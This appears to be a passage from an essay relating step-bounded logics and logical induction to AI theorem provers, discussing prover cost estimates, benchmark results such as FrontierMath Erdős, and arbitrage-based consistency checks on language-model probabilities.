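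*OEIS Open* (2026) tests models on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. With a $50 cap, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of them, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On a subset of 100 conjectures with a $200 cap, Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 29%. This suggests the larger budget helped, but the subset may have been easier.

A Lean proof guarantees only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended one. Moalla and colleagues report that h1 found a short disproof of a Lean formalization of the Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture has been proved, but the formalization left out a hypothesis.

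### What the learned estimates measure

NanoProof's critic guides the search as credences might, but its estimates are not credences. It predicts the depth of the remaining proof rather than the number of steps, and Drapkin and Perlis's clock also measures depth. So the critic estimates how hard a goal is to prove, assuming it has a proof. It learns from completed proofs, which contain no unprovable goals, so its training gives it no reason to predict a great depth for a false goal. A logical inductor's credence in a refutable sentence, by contrast, must go to 0.

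*LEVER* (2026) describes a prover that estimates costs more directly. A language model reads an open goal and 40 worked examples, then estimates the length of the proof and places the cost of proving the goal in one of seven price ranges, on a scale from $0.016 to $0.512. *LEVER* measures how far such estimates are from the actual values on a set of calibration problems. Making the estimates takes up only 0.89% of the prover's spending.

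Halpern and Pass's agent needs estimates like these to decide what to compute, and logical induction does not supply them. LEVER gets them from experience with similar goals, but it adjusts them to improve the search as well as to be accurate. It multiplies the estimated proof length by 0.2 so that the search will explore shorter proofs, which makes the result a poor guide to the proof's actual length.

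*VERITAS* (2026) uses a critic whose values lie between 0 and 1, which makes them look more like credences. When the search chooses between states, meaning partly finished proofs, it gives each one a score of

V + c√(ln(N + 1)/(1 + m)),

where V is the critic's value, N counts visits to the parent state, m counts visits to the state itself, and c is a constant. Let c = 1 and N = 20. A state with value 0.8 and 15 visits scores about 1.24, while one with value 0.3 and two visits scores about 1.31, so the search prefers the less promising state because it has hardly explored it. A bettor would have no reason to do this, since she gains nothing by buying the worse ticket. A searcher might learn something.

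A prover's confidence that it will succeed also differs from its confidence that the statement is true. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 100 settled conjectures, a well-calibrated forecast of success would average 0.66 at a $25 cap and 0.73 at $150. A larger budget alone should not raise credence in the conjecture, and by the "no expected net update" theorem a logical inductor eventually learns this.

### Written reasoning without a checker

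A language model reasons by writing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a token budget limits how much it can write. This budget differs from the step bound n because the model draws each token from a probability distribution that it learned from text, and nothing in this process ensures that a new sentence follows from the earlier ones.

So n-entailment does not limit what the model asserts. The model can assert something that its premises do not entail at any n, and it can assert in one word something that takes a long derivation to establish. For example, a model whose training text mentioned Cole's factorisation can say that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime without multiplying anything. Larger token budgets may well make the model's answers more accurate, but this would be a fact about the trained model, not a consequence of the logic.

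*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a project called First Proof, which provides evidence that written arguments often fail. Its organisers gave four AI systems ten research problems for which the contributors had short, unpublished proofs. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions written in ordinary mathematical prose. At least one submission passed for seven of the problems, and none passed for the other three. The referees also judged novelty and exposition, so a failing grade doesn't necessarily mean that a step was invalid.

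Even a correct written proof has no definite number of steps. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, with an 18-page argument, and the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Most of the difference came from a single deep result that was missing from Lean's library. The paper could cite this result but the Lean proof had to derive it, so in the terms of the logic, the two versions started from different premises.

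Step-bounded logics apply again when a proof checker is added, because whatever text a model writes, the part that Lean accepts is a derivation by sound rules. When a proof fails, VERITAS keeps the steps before Lean's first error and continues the search from there.

### Betting against a model's answers

Language models can also state probabilities, and one can test whether these are consistent without knowing which statements are true. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) proposes an arbitrage measure, which treats a model's probabilities as prices and calculates the profit an opponent could guarantee by betting at those prices.

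The opponent trades with a logarithmic market maker, an automatic bookmaker whose price moves as people trade. Moving the price of a statement from a to p pays ln(p/a) dollars if the statement is true and ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) if it is false. Either amount can be negative, in which case the opponent pays. Suppose a model gives a statement probability a and its negation probability b. The opponent does best by moving the prices to some p and 1 − p, choosing p so that she wins the same amount either way. Her certain profit is then

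−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The opponent's certain profit is 0 when a + b = 1. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the opponent moves the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45 and is sure to win about 1.01 cents. Answers fail the test when the certain profit is at least 1 cent, so this pair just fails, while 0.6 and 0.45 pass with a profit of about a quarter of a cent. The test is stricter for probabilities near 0 and 1. For example, 0.01 and 0.95 sum to 0.96, which is closer to 1 than the 1.05 from 0.6 and 0.45, but they allow a profit of about 1.6 cents.

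The test resembles the logical induction criterion in treating probabilities as prices and penalising those that let a bettor profit. There are several differences:

- The arbitrageur bets once on a few related statements, and her profit must be certain, whereas a trader in logical induction can go on betting forever.
- The logarithmic market maker limits how much she can win, so the profit measures how inconsistent the answers are. A logical inductor sells any number of shares at a fixed price, so a trader could win any amount from a pair of prices such as 0.6 and 0.5 on a single day.
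- Whoever designs the test supplies the logical relation, such as that between a statement and its negation. Traders can use any pattern that a fast program can find.

Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other. A model that answers 0.5 to everything passes every negation check, but it would fail the logical induction criterion because its credence in theorems would never rise. A logical inductor could fail the check on any particular day, since the criterion permits failures on any finite number of days. The arbitrage measure is more useful for judging an existing model, though it doesn't measure whether consistent answers are accurate.

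### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

FrontierMath Erdős is an evaluation with an explicit budget. The research organisation Epoch AI published the first results in September 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult from the 652 problems still open on the site. An AI system has one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with at most $300 and 72 hours per attempt. It has the usual mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but no internet access.

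A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, disproving number 74 for $218 and proving number 126 for $247. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, resolved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. The table lists every conjecture the model resolved in any attempt.

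| Conjecture | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All ten attempts at conjectures 74 and 126 succeeded for less than $300, so GPT-6 Astra's lead over the other four models is probably not luck. For conjectures 548 and 571, one success in three attempts shows only that some process leads to p, which is what ⟨n⟩Bp expresses. The logic doesn't represent how likely the agent is to find such a process, which someone paying for the attempts would want to know.

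"Unsolved within budget" shows that one model, with one set of tools, produced no proof that Lean would accept before its money or time ran out. It doesn't show that the model lacked the right idea, since it may have found an argument that was too laborious to write in Lean. Nor does it show that a second attempt would fail, or that the conjecture is hard to settle by other means. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them by a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. So at least 15 of the 66 that GPT-6 Astra left unsolved in its official run had a proof or disproof, and GPT-6 Astra found three of these in its further attempts. A failed run would also look the same if the conjecture were independent of Lean's axioms, in which case no budget would be enough.

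A mistake about prices shows that a reasoner's beliefs about its budget matter too. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the evaluators charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. At the true prices, the unsuccessful runs cost $545 to $572 each. The evaluators later counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at those prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of conjecture 1. But when the model had really spent $300, its budget tool showed about $140 left. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the model might have behaved differently had it known the true figure. Bjerring and Skipper's logic can't represent this kind of error because its agent has no beliefs about n.

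Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, which is $300 divided by a success rate of 3%. This is correct for the official run, but further spending produced fewer solutions per dollar. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and resolved five conjectures, or about $44,000 each.

### Can a trained model satisfy either formalism?

A prover with a reliable checker meets half of what a step-bounded logic requires, because whatever it proves is n-entailed for some n. The other half is that it can prove everything its premises n-entail. A language model that gives every token some positive probability can do this in a weak sense almost automatically, since for any proof that fits within its limits, some possible run writes it out. But that run might have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If "can prove" means succeeding in most attempts, whether a model meets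 the requirement is an empirical question, and the 458 theorems with short known proofs are a suitable test.

A trained model that no longer changes and has a fixed token budget cannot be a logical inductor, however well it was trained. Its credence in a given sentence is the same on every day, so it already equals its limit. (If the model's answers are random, we can use their average, which a program can calculate as accurately as we like.) The limits of a logical inductor are coherent, and the impossibility proof shows that no program can compute coherent credences for all the sentences of arithmetic.

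The argument doesn't apply if the system keeps learning or gets more computing time each day than the day before. Such a system could in principle be a logical inductor, but no experiment could establish this, because any finite record of credences is compatible with both meeting the criterion and failing it. Establishing it would take a proof about the system's program, like the one Garrabrant and colleagues gave for their algorithm.
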